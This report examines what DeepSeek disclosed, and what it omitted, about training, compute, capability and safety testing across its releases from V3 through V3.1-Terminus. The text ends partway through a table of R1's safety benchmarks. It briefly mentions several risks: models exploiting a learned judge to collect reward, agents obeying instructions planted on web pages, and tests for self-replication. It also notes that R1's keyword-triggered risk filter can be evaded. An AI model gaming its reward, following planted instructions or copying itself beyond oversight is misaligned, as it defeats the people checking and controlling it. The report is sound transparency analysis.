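# What DeepSeek disclosed and left out in its model releases after R1

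## Release documents, and what the V3 and R1 reports contained

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, founded in 2023, that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. It became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published full technical reports with both R1 and its predecessor, V3, which came out in December 2024. For most of 2025 it documented new models in much shorter texts, then returned to a fuller report with V3.2 in December. None of the documents released with V3.1 or V3.2 contains a safety test or an assessment of how much harm the model could do. The contents of the V3 and R1 reports show how large a change this was.

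### Open weights and the documents that come with them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek calls its models "open-source", but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open models come without their training code and data, and that "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

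A developer loses most of its control over a model once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer loses. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters that a hosted service can use to block harmful requests. Users can also train the model further, and people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or take them back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

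With a hosted model, a company can partly make up for a poor safety test after launch. With an open-weight model, publication is the last decision the developer fully controls, and the people who run the model take on its risks. They have more use for the developer's safety findings than customers of a hosted service do, because no company runs the model for them. Casper and colleagues note that R1's open release did let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. But outsiders can start only when copies are already circulating, and they learn little about the training data by testing the finished weights.

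A model release can come with several kinds of document. A technical report is the developer's paper on a model's architecture, training and test results, and is usually not peer-reviewed. A system card, common among US developers, is a long document that reports safety tests and the developer's judgment of the risks. A model card is much shorter. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 while at Google. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the model card is the page visitors see beside the weights. DeepSeek also posts a news note for each release, often only a screenful of bullet points.

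Hugging Face's model card template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but developers don't have to fill it in. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two models had a card, and about three quarters had some safety-specific field, but many of these fields held only a broad warning that the model "may generate harmful content" and did not say what the developer had tested. How thorough a card was varied with the developer's usual practice rather than the model's popularity.

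Five questions make it possible to compare one DeepSeek release with the next:

1. **Architecture and method.** How did DeepSeek build the model, and by what steps did it train it?
2. **Training data.** What material did it use, from where, in what proportions and after what filtering?
3. **Compute.** How much calculation did the training take, on what hardware, and what does the figure leave out?
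4. **Capability results.** How well does the model perform, on which tests and under which settings?
5. **Safety evaluation or risk assessment.** Did DeepSeek test whether the model gives harmful help, behaves dangerously or lends itself to misuse, and did it publish the results or any judgment of the risk?

The fifth question is about testing, which is different from safety training. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests without publishing how often it refuses. An omission from a document is only weak evidence that the company didn't do the work, since it may have done it without publishing it.

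### The V3 report, December 2024

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's architecture and methods in detail. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. Each of these layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, from which a router selects eight for each token. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any given token, which lowers the cost of running it.

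The V3 report describes DeepSeek's engineering in detail, including how it balanced work among the model's experts. Routers tend to overload a few popular experts, and the conventional remedy, a penalty in the training objective, can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number the router adds to the expert's score when choosing eight experts for each token. After every training step, the bias falls by a fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and rises by the same amount if it was underloaded. DeepSeek published the amount (0.001), the point at which it froze the biases (after 14.3 trillion tokens), and comparison runs with and without the method on models of about 16 and 229 billion parameters. It wrote at similar length about training in an 8-bit number format, which saves memory and time, and about scheduling work across processors so that communication between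 them does not delay the calculation. It also listed requests to chip makers.

The V3 report covers training data in about a page. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which it described as "high-quality and diverse". Compared with V2, it raised the share of mathematics and programming, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and removed more duplication. It did not name any sources or give the share of any category, and it mentioned no filter for harmful material when describing how it assembled the data. For post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, DeepSeek reported 1.5 million examples. An internal R1 model wrote the reasoning examples. An older model, V2.5, wrote the rest, and human annotators checked those. The *DeepSeek V3* entry in the OSAI Index, an independent database that scores models on openness, notes "a fair bit of detail" on architecture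 in the report but lists both the pre-training and post-training data as undocumented.

The compute figures became the best-known part of the report. DeepSeek measured compute in hours on Nvidia's H800 processor and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
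| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's compute figures are consistent with each other. At its stated rate of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes the 2.664 million hours listed in the table. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs would complete those hours in about 54 days, which fits the "less than two months" that DeepSeek reported. The figures cover only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and trial experiments, and the table has no line for the internal R1 model whose output was used in post-training. Still, few developers break down their compute by stage, and outsiders can use these hours to estimate the total number of arithmetic operations.

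Capability results take up many pages of the V3 report. For the finished chat model, DeepSeek published 22 scores alongside those of six other models and reported the prompts, output limits and number of repeated runs it used. The comparison includes tests on which V3 scored lower than another model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, V3 solved 42.0% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8%.

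The V3 report contains almost nothing on safety, and neither of the two passages that look relevant is a safety evaluation. One results table has a "Safety" column, where V3 scores 87.0, or 89.5 by majority vote over six attempts. The test used, RewardBench, measures how well a model judges answers written by others, not how it responds to dangerous requests. Elsewhere DeepSeek mentioned using constitutional AI, a technique in which a model's own judgments, guided by written principles, supply the feedback for training. The report does not include the principles, and the benefit DeepSeek reported was better performance in "subjective evaluations". The limitations acknowledged at the end do not include misuse. They are that V3 needs a lot of hardware, which could burden small teams, and that it could run faster.

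The shorter documents did not fill the gap. According to the OSAI Index, V3's model card has a basic summary but no information on intended uses, biases, risks or limitations. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's own license for V3 has an attachment restricting certain uses, but these restrictions are not evidence of how the model behaves.

### The R1 preprint, January 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on R1, is about a third as long as the V3 report. It concentrates on the idea that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, by trying answers and receiving rewards, with no worked examples to imitate. To show this, DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly on V3's pre-trained base.

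The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, works as follows. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The training program then computes how far that reward lies from the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely, within limits that keep each update small. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers to a mathematics problem, and the four correct answers earn 1 point each while the others earn 0. Each correct answer then has an *A* of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods train a second network, often as big as the model itself, to predict the reward. This method uses the group's average reward instead, which takes far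 less computation.

The rewards for R1-Zero came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the proper markers. DeepSeek said it avoided using another neural network as the judge because a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses and collect reward for bad answers. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

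R1 went through four stages of training to fix this. DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base on "thousands" of long, readable reasoning examples, then ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only correct answers. It then added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and retrained the V3 base on all 800,000. A last round of reinforcement learning covered every kind of request. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which companies seldom do.

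The R1 preprint is strong on method and good on capability. For data, it gives sample counts and broad categories, but not the number or origin of the questions DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. It gives no GPU hours or cost, although DeepSeek had published both for V3 less than four weeks earlier. DeepSeek was therefore already disclosing less about compute before any of the shorter releases of 2025.

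The preprint contains more about safety than the V3 report, but only about training. In the last stage, DeepSeek rewarded the model for helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged helpfulness on the final summary alone but harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch "potential risks, biases, or harmful content". The preprint does not define harmful content or measure the result of the training, such as how often R1 refused dangerous requests or how easily users could persuade it to comply. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, compared with 68.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to R1 declining certain questions "after safety RL", and wrote that R1 could exceed 70% without that training. This loss of accuracy is the only effect of safety training that the preprint quantifies, and DeepSeek did not say which questions the model had learned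 to decline. It did not publish safety test results for R1 until September 2025.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models alongside R1, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 samples. It gave them no reinforcement learning, and the samples predate the stage in which R1 received its harmlessness rewards, so the small models missed the only safety training that the preprint describes. The general samples, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3, may have included safety examples, but the preprint does not specify whether they did. The small models are also the easiest versions for people to run on their own machines.

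R1's omissions were not unusual among open-weight models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025 for five safeguards suited to open weights: filtering harmful training data, training models to resist tampering, testing what tampering can bring out, releasing in stages, and tracing copies. They found no mention of any of the five for R1, or for three other models, from LG, Z.ai and the group behind Llada. Six of the ten did mention filtering, some in only a sentence or two. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and they did not count ordinary safety training, which excluded R1's harmlessness stage. Their survey still shows that DeepSeek did not abandon a practice of full disclosure in 2025, because it had never had one. It had shared its methods freely, and those were mostly what its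 shorter releases could leave out.

### Releases from V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek (2026) keeps a dated index of its news posts on its developer site. Four-digit suffixes in the model names stand for a month and day. This report follows Sebastian Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* on how the 2025 models relate to one another.

- **December 26, 2024:** V3.
- **January 20, 2025:** R1, with the same architecture as V3 and further training for reasoning.
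- **March 25, 2025:** V3-0324.
- **May 28, 2025:** R1-0528, which DeepSeek called a minor upgrade.
- **August 21, 2025:** V3.1, a single model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning.
- **September 22, 2025:** V3.1-Terminus, a small improvement on V3.1.
- **September 29, 2025:** V3.2-Exp, an experimental model built on V3.1-Terminus, with a cheaper way of handling long inputs.
- **December 1, 2025:** V3.2, with the same architecture as V3.2-Exp.
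- **April 24, 2026:** V4 Preview, in two sizes: V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active) and V4-Flash (284 billion, 13 billion active).
- **August 13, 2026:** V4-Pro, general release.
- **August 21, 2026:** V4-Flash-Vision-Exp.
- **September 10, 2026:** V4.1-Flash.
- **October 17, 2026:** V4.1-Flash-1017.

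## Model cards and short notes, from V3-0324 to V3.1-Terminus (March to September 2025)

DeepSeek released four models between March and September 2025: V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.1-Terminus. Each came with weights, a model card and a news note, but none had its own technical report. The R1-0528 card cites the R1 preprint, and the other three cite the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The table shows how fully the documents answer the five questions.

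| Release | Architecture and method | Training data | Compute | Capability results | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | Same structure as V3; no method | Nothing | Nothing | 4 tests, against V3 | None |
| R1-0528 | Unnamed changes to post-training | Nothing | "Increased", with no figure | 16 tests, most against R1 | None |
| V3.1 | Longer training on long texts; new number format | Token counts for long texts only | Nothing | 17 tests, against V3-0324 and R1-0528 | None |
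| V3.1-Terminus | Same structure as V3; no method | Nothing | Nothing | 12 tests, against V3.1 | None |

### V3-0324

DeepSeek put V3-0324 on Hugging Face on March 24, 2025, at first "without a formal announcement", as The Edge Malaysia reported. In a news note the next day, DeepSeek (2025) listed improvements in reasoning, web development and tool use in three short bullet points. TechNode (2025) noted that the company had not yet released a system card. DeepSeek had not published one for V3 either.

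The model card is longer, but most of it is for people who want to run the model. A user's copy of the card, on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3 0324* page, gives four scores beside those of V3. The largest gain was in accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6% to 59.4%. DeepSeek also listed better Chinese writing, translation and function calling (the ability to request an action from other software), but gave no figures for these. It did not explain what training had produced any of the improvements.

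The card shows how DeepSeek set up its own chat service. The system prompt, an instruction the model receives before each conversation, consists of two sentences that name the assistant and its maker and give the date. A much longer prompt for web searches covers citations, formatting and length. Neither prompt mentions harmful requests. DeepSeek also disclosed how its paid interface handles temperature, which controls how random the output is. The interface converts the usual setting of 1.0 to 0.3, so outside testers who choose 1.0 will get more random answers from a downloaded copy than from the paid interface.

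TechNode reported that the model had grown from 671 billion parameters to 685 billion, but DeepSeek described the structure as "exactly the same". The discrepancy probably comes from how the parameters were counted. A post on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, also gives 685 billion for R1-0528, and attributes 14 billion of them to an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead.

DeepSeek moved V3-0324 to the MIT License, which places almost no conditions on use. V3's license had restricted certain uses, and those restrictions were the closest that release came to addressing misuse. Microsoft offers V3-0324 to its cloud customers, and its *DeepSeek V3 0324* catalog page warns that Microsoft and external researchers found V3 "to be less aligned". DeepSeek's model card contains no comparable warning.

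*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on that year's last model, disclosed that DeepSeek had used a method called Keep Routing since V3-0324, released more than eight months earlier. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, small differences between the two programs can send the same token to different experts, so that the update changes parameters that did not produce the answer. Keep Routing records which experts handled each token during generation and uses the same ones in the update. DeepSeek wrote that it had found this "crucial" for stable training. The March card mentions neither Keep Routing nor reinforcement learning.

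The missing information on data has not become public in the same way. The OSAI Index, which treats V3-0324 as the finished model of the V3 family, can give only the number of post-training examples from the original V3 report. DeepSeek has not said whether that number also applies to the update.

### R1-0528

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on Hugging Face on May 28 without a description or comparison with other models, according to a Reuters report in Ammon News, *China's DeepSeek releases an update to its R1 reasoning model*. A company representative had told a WeChat group that it was a "minor trial upgrade". DeepSeek formally announced the release later that day. Caixin's *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (2025) called it a major upgrade.

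The test results support Caixin's description better than DeepSeek's. A user's copy of the card, on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page, gives a score of 87.5% on AIME 2025, up from 70.0% for the January model. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the score rose from 41.7% to 79.4%. DeepSeek attributed the improvement to longer reasoning, reporting that the model used an average of 23,000 tokens on each AIME question, up from 12,000. The card also lists the sampling settings, the output limit and the number of answers per question (16), so other people can try to reproduce the scores.

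It is much less clear how DeepSeek got the model to reason for longer. In the card, DeepSeek credits "increased computational resources" and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms during post-training", but does not quantify the resources or name the mechanisms. According to the ModelScope post, the model has the same base as R1 and only the post-training changed. The R1 preprint therefore still describes the starting point, but there is no public account of what DeepSeek changed. NVIDIA (2025), which hosts a version of R1-0528, lists that January preprint as the reference for the model.

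DeepSeek also claimed fewer hallucinations, meaning false or misleading statements. The card gives no figure for this, but GDN Online reported that a DeepSeek WeChat post put the reduction at about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarizing. The model's score on the card for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 30.1% to 27.8%. Both results can be right, since a model can become more faithful to a text it is given while recalling slightly fewer facts. But DeepSeek did not name the test behind the 45–50% figure, so nobody outside the company can repeat it.

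At the same time, DeepSeek released a smaller model, made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on reasoning written by R1-0528. It scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, ten points above Alibaba's own finished version. DeepSeek had given the number of training examples for January's small models, but it did not for this one. It also did not indicate whether the examples included refusals of harmful requests.

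### V3.1

V3.1, released on August 21, was the largest change of the four. DeepSeek had previously used separate models for direct answers (V3) and reasoning (R1). V3.1 was its first hybrid, a model that can do both, which Raschka distinguishes from dedicated reasoning models like R1. In the news note, DeepSeek called V3.1 "our first step toward the agent era". An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The rest of the note covers features, prices and download links.

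The model card on Hugging Face contains the only substantial account of training in any of the four releases. DeepSeek started from the original V3 base model and trained it further on long texts, in two phases. The first used texts of up to 32,000 tokens and the second texts of up to 128,000. V3 had gone through the same two phases, but V3.1's were much longer:

| Phase | Tokens used for V3.1 | Increase over V3 | Implied tokens for V3 |
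|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-token texts | 630 billion | 10 times | 63 billion |
| 128,000-token texts | 209 billion | 3.3 times | about 63 billion |
| Total | 839 billion | about 6.6 times | about 126 billion |

The total matches the 840 billion tokens in the news note and is nearly 6% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. DeepSeek described the new material only as "additional long documents", without saying whether these were books, code, legal papers or text generated by other models. The results table also includes no test designed to measure how well V3.1 handles long inputs, although that was the purpose of the extra training.

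In the card, DeepSeek also announced a new number format, UE8M0 FP8. V3.1, like V3, uses 8-bit numbers, which cannot cover a wide range of values with much precision, so the numbers in each block share a scale factor by which the program multiplies them. In UE8M0, all eight bits of the scale factor encode an exponent, so every scale factor is a power of two. DeepSeek wrote that it had used the format for the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it runs) to make V3.1 compatible with "microscaling data formats", a family of formats that use shared scale factors. It did not name the hardware it had in mind or publish a comparison with the earlier format. The V3 report, by contrast, had explained the choice of 8-bit training at length.

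The most useful part of the card for developers is probably the chat template, which specifies exactly how to format a conversation for the model. The template also selects the mode. For an answer with reasoning, a program ends the prompt with a marker that opens a reasoning passage. For a direct answer, it ends the prompt with the marker that closes such a passage, so the model answers without reasoning first. The card also specifies how to describe tools to the model and how the model formats its tool calls, and it includes sample transcripts of coding and search tasks.

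The card doesn't explain how DeepSeek taught one model both modes. It could have trained on a mixture of examples from the start, taught one mode after the other, or trained separate models and combined their output. The choice affects safety as well as performance. In R1's training, DeepSeek had judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. A direct answer has no reasoning to judge, and a model that refuses a request in one mode may comply with it in the other. DeepSeek published separate capability scores for the two modes but no refusal rates for either.

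DeepSeek later disclosed part of this in the V3.2 report, which states that Terminus and V3.2-Exp, the experimental model that followed it, "share an identical post-training strategy". According to the report, DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp and V3.2 by first training a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, then using the specialists' answers as training examples for the final model, and finishing with a single round of reinforcement learning across all fields. Different models generated the examples for the two modes. Terminus must therefore have had broadly the same training. V3.1 may have had it too, but DeepSeek does not say so in the report.

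V3.1's post-training data remains unknown. DeepSeek gave the number of examples for V3 and for R1's main fine-tuning stage, but not for V3.1. NVIDIA's page for the model lists dataset properties as "Undisclosed". The model card also omits GPU hours and costs. Outsiders can estimate the compute for the two long-text phases from their token counts, but they have no comparable figure for post-training, which DeepSeek credited with the improvement in tool use.

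Without reasoning, V3.1 solved 66.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, compared with 45.4% for V3-0324. On Terminal-bench, which tests work at a command line, it scored 31.3%, compared with 13.3% for V3-0324. DeepSeek also included less flattering results. With reasoning switched on, V3.1 scored 15.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, slightly below R1-0528's 17.7%.

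Some scores are hard to compare across cards. R1-0528's own card reports 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the V3.1 card reports 44.6% for the same model. DeepSeek got the lower score with its "internal code agent framework", the software that lets the model read files and run commands during the test. The earlier card does not name the setup it used. V3.1 leads R1-0528 by about 8 points if the higher score is used and about 21 if the lower one is. The V3.1 card's comparison is fairer because it uses one setup for all the models, but outsiders cannot check it without the framework.

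None of the 17 tests measures whether V3.1 helps with harmful requests or misuses the tools it can now operate. The US government later tested V3.1 and R1-0528 and published results on security.

### V3.1-Terminus

DeepSeek released Terminus on September 22 to fix problems users had reported with V3.1, which sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer or inserted stray characters. In the news note, DeepSeek (2025) promised "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars", along with better coding and search agents. The model card on Hugging Face, *DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus*, makes a weaker claim, referring only to "reducing instances" of both faults.

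Neither document gives evidence that the language problem improved. Counts of mixed-language answers before and after the update would have been enough, and DeepSeek knew how to automate them because it had rewarded R1 during training for staying in one language. The note also claims "more stable & reliable outputs across benchmarks", but the card can't show greater stability because it gives only one score per test for each model and no measure of variation between runs.

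The evidence that the agents improved is better, but mixed. Scores rose from 66.0% to 68.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.3% to 36.7% on Terminal-bench. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the score rose from 30.0% to 38.5%, but on the Chinese version it fell from 49.2% to 45.0%. DeepSeek had also changed the search agent's tools and instructions. The V3.1 scores in the comparison are the ones it published in August, so it apparently did not retest the older model with the new tools. Some of the change in the search scores may therefore come from the tools rather than the model.

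DeepSeek acknowledged that one group of attention-layer parameters did not conform to the UE8M0 format, and promised to correct this defect in a later release. The card does not describe how DeepSeek trained Terminus or on what data. The V3.2 report later described the data for V3.2's continued pre-training as matching the long-text data "used for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus". This reveals little because DeepSeek never published the composition of the earlier data.

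### Whether an update needs a new report

One defense of these short documents is that all four models were updates to a design DeepSeek had already described in detail. DeepSeek did not make this argument outright, but implied it by referring readers of its cards to the V3 report for the model's structure and the method of training on long texts. It had also released four models in six months, and a full report for each would have repeated a great deal.

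The defense holds for architecture, which did not change between V3 and Terminus. A developer who had read the V3 report and the new chat templates could run any of the four models. The defense is weaker for training, because post-training accounts for most of the differences between these models, and the earlier reports could not describe changes that DeepSeek had not yet made. For example, Keep Routing, which DeepSeek considered crucial, appears in neither the V3 report nor the R1 preprint.

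The defense is weak for safety. V3-0324 and V3.1 have the same architecture, but V3.1 scored 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Post-training that changes a model's skills this much could also make it refuse dangerous requests more or less often. DeepSeek had seen a related effect when safety training made R1 decline questions that V3 would answer. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery was also an update to an existing model.

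Tool use adds risks that a chat model doesn't have. An agent that reads web pages can come across instructions planted by an attacker, and an agent with a command line can act on them. A safety test of V3 as a chatbot would not have covered these risks. DeepSeek had published no such test with V3 or R1, so it had no earlier safety results to cite for these updates.

DeepSeek reran a dozen capability tests for Terminus, its smallest update, and printed the old and new scores side by side. It could have done the same with a fixed set of safety tests, which would have added a few rows to the table and not required a full report.

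## Safety information published outside the release documents, September 2025

Three new pieces of safety information about DeepSeek's models appeared in September 2025, none of them as part of a model release. On September 1, less than two weeks after V3.1 came out, the company posted a general description of how it trains its models. On September 16, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had privately tested for some of the most serious risks of advanced AI. The next day, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with safety test results for the model in its supplement.

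### The training-methods document

DeepSeek's September 1 document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, is a few pages long and written for ordinary users. DeepSeek wrote that it wanted to help people use its models well and to protect their "right to know and control". Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document appeared while Beijing was tightening oversight of the AI industry.

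DeepSeek said its pre-training data consisted of public information from the internet and data licensed from other companies. It did not name those companies or say what share of the data came from each source. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, notes that DeepSeek's disclosures also do not make clear how much it crawled the web itself and how much it used existing public datasets.

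The passage on filtering was more informative. DeepSeek wrote that automatic filters remove raw text containing "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement". It said it also uses algorithms and manual review to look for statistical biases, and tries to remove personal information such as credit card numbers. The V3 report had not mentioned any filter for harmful material, and Casper and colleagues found none mentioned for R1. But DeepSeek did not explain how the filters decide what to remove, how much they remove, or which models' data went through them. Its list covers offensive and legally risky material but not technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, which a filter against severe misuse would need to catch.

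DeepSeek wrote that its researchers produce question-and-answer pairs for post-training, by hand or automatically. It said a small portion may draw on anonymized user input, and that users can opt out. It also said it makes "specialized safety data" to align its models with human values, but did not disclose how many examples this data contains, what subjects it covers or what effect it has. The statement suggests that safety examples are a normal part of DeepSeek's post-training, but it does not establish whether any particular model, including the small models released with R1, was trained on them.

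Chow quotes DeepSeek as calling hallucination "unavoidable" for now. The company listed three remedies: better training data, better alignment methods, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model consults relevant documents before it answers. In May it had claimed a 45–50% reduction in hallucination for R1-0528, but the September document contains neither that figure nor any error rate. DeepSeek also pointed to the warning labels on its welcome page, below generated text and at the bottom of the chat window. Those labels are part of its own app, so anyone who builds a service on a downloaded model has to add them.

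DeepSeek said its measures against misuse include "conducting model safety assessments" and "performing red team testing", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The release documents for V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 contain no such tests. DeepSeek did not identify the models it had tested or publish any results. It named privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse concerns, but not cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control.

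The document treats all of DeepSeek's models together, so a developer choosing between R1 and V3.1 could not use it to compare them. For details of individual models, DeepSeek referred readers to the "comprehensive technical reports" that it said it publishes for each one. It had published such reports for V3 and R1, but its three latest releases had only model cards and news notes.

### Reported tests for frontier risks

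The training-methods document did not specify what DeepSeek's safety assessments had looked for. Two weeks later, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who said DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most advanced models might pose. *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication*, published by the cryptocurrency news site CoinCentral, attributes the news to "sources" in its summary and to "a person familiar with the matter" in its main text. It adds that the tests focused on self-replication and cyber-offense. Self-replication means that a model copies itself onto other machines without human oversight, which could make it very hard to shut down. Cyber-offense is the ability to break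 into or damage computer systems.

Neither account identifies the models DeepSeek tested, the dates, the methods or the results, and DeepSeek did not comment. An evaluation of January's R1 would reveal little about V3.1, which DeepSeek had trained to use a web browser and a command line. The tests could have influenced DeepSeek's decision to publish a model's weights only if it ran them before the release. Without the results, readers cannot tell whether the tests found serious risks. The claim that the tests took place relies on anonymous sources, although DeepSeek had said in general terms on September 1 that it assessed its models.

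Outsiders could test DeepSeek's published weights themselves. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had already studied V3-0324 and R1-0528. CoinCentral reports that the laboratory found no Chinese model dangerous enough to justify halting development, but that it wanted stronger safeguards in DeepSeek's latest models, particularly against self-replication.

Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, offered one reason a company might run such tests without disclosing them. As Chang and Hsiao report her view, American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money. Chinese companies expect the opposite effect, since regulators and investors in China are less likely to accept a model that its own developer has described as risky. Other experts said that Chinese companies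 keep a low profile to avoid damaging market confidence.

A later survey, AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), is consistent with this. It reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new kinds of risk from their products. DeepSeek's silence was therefore normal among Chinese companies. The survey cannot show that Sun's explanation is right, and DeepSeek has never given a reason. Her explanation also has to fit with the fact that DeepSeek published unflattering safety results in *Nature* the next day. The company may have been more willing to disclose offensive or illegal answers than dangerous abilities. It may also have disclosed more because the journal's referees asked questions.

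### Peer review of the R1 paper

R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that described the model as if it were a person and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. The January preprint described safety training, but the only measured effect it reported was a loss of accuracy on a Chinese knowledge test. The supplement to the *Nature* version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains a safety report of about eleven pages. It also includes a short statement about V3's training data and the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek had not published before.

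Two referees spoke publicly about the review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, called it "a very welcome precedent" and told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks if companies do not share this kind of information. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve its methods. He also thought it too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models, and he doubted that the reasoning R1 writes out shows how it reaches an answer.

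The referees also asked about OpenAI, whose models' output DeepSeek had used to train R1, press reports in January had suggested. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model would have absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but he found the answer plausible because other laboratories had obtained strong results with DeepSeek's method alone. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so nobody outside the company could check its answer directly. The review of the safety results was similarly limited, because referees normally assess how a company ran its tests and do not rerun them.

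### The risk control system

DeepSeek tested the safety of R1 both as a bare model and within its online service, which adds a risk control system. After each exchange, this system checks the user's message against a list of keywords common in unsafe conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 in a prewritten prompt. V3 checks the answer against eleven safety standards and lists by number any that the answer breaks. The service uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

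The safety report includes the whole prompt. Its standards rule out help with weapons, drugs, hacking, fraud and self-harm, as well as bigoted language, invented personal data, and promises the model cannot keep, such as offering to phone someone. Several of the standards go beyond what most people would call safety. Answers must comply with "local policies, laws, and regulations", and they should not explain how to get around network restrictions or predict an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months.

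DeepSeek recommended that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar system and adapt the standards to their needs. These providers can copy the prompt and download V3's weights for free, but DeepSeek did not publish the keyword list that determines which conversations V3 reviews. Because the program checks only the user's message against this list, a harmful request in ordinary words could avoid review no matter what R1 wrote in reply.

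### Results on six public tests

DeepSeek reported scores on six public safety benchmarks. It took the scores for four of them from HELM, a testing platform at Stanford University, as they stood in April 2025, and ran the other two, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, itself. A higher score means safer responses. When the risk control system blocked a request, DeepSeek counted that as a safe response.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | R1 without risk controls |
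|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | Illegal items, physical harm, fraud, child abuse, self-harm | 97.5 | No separate score |
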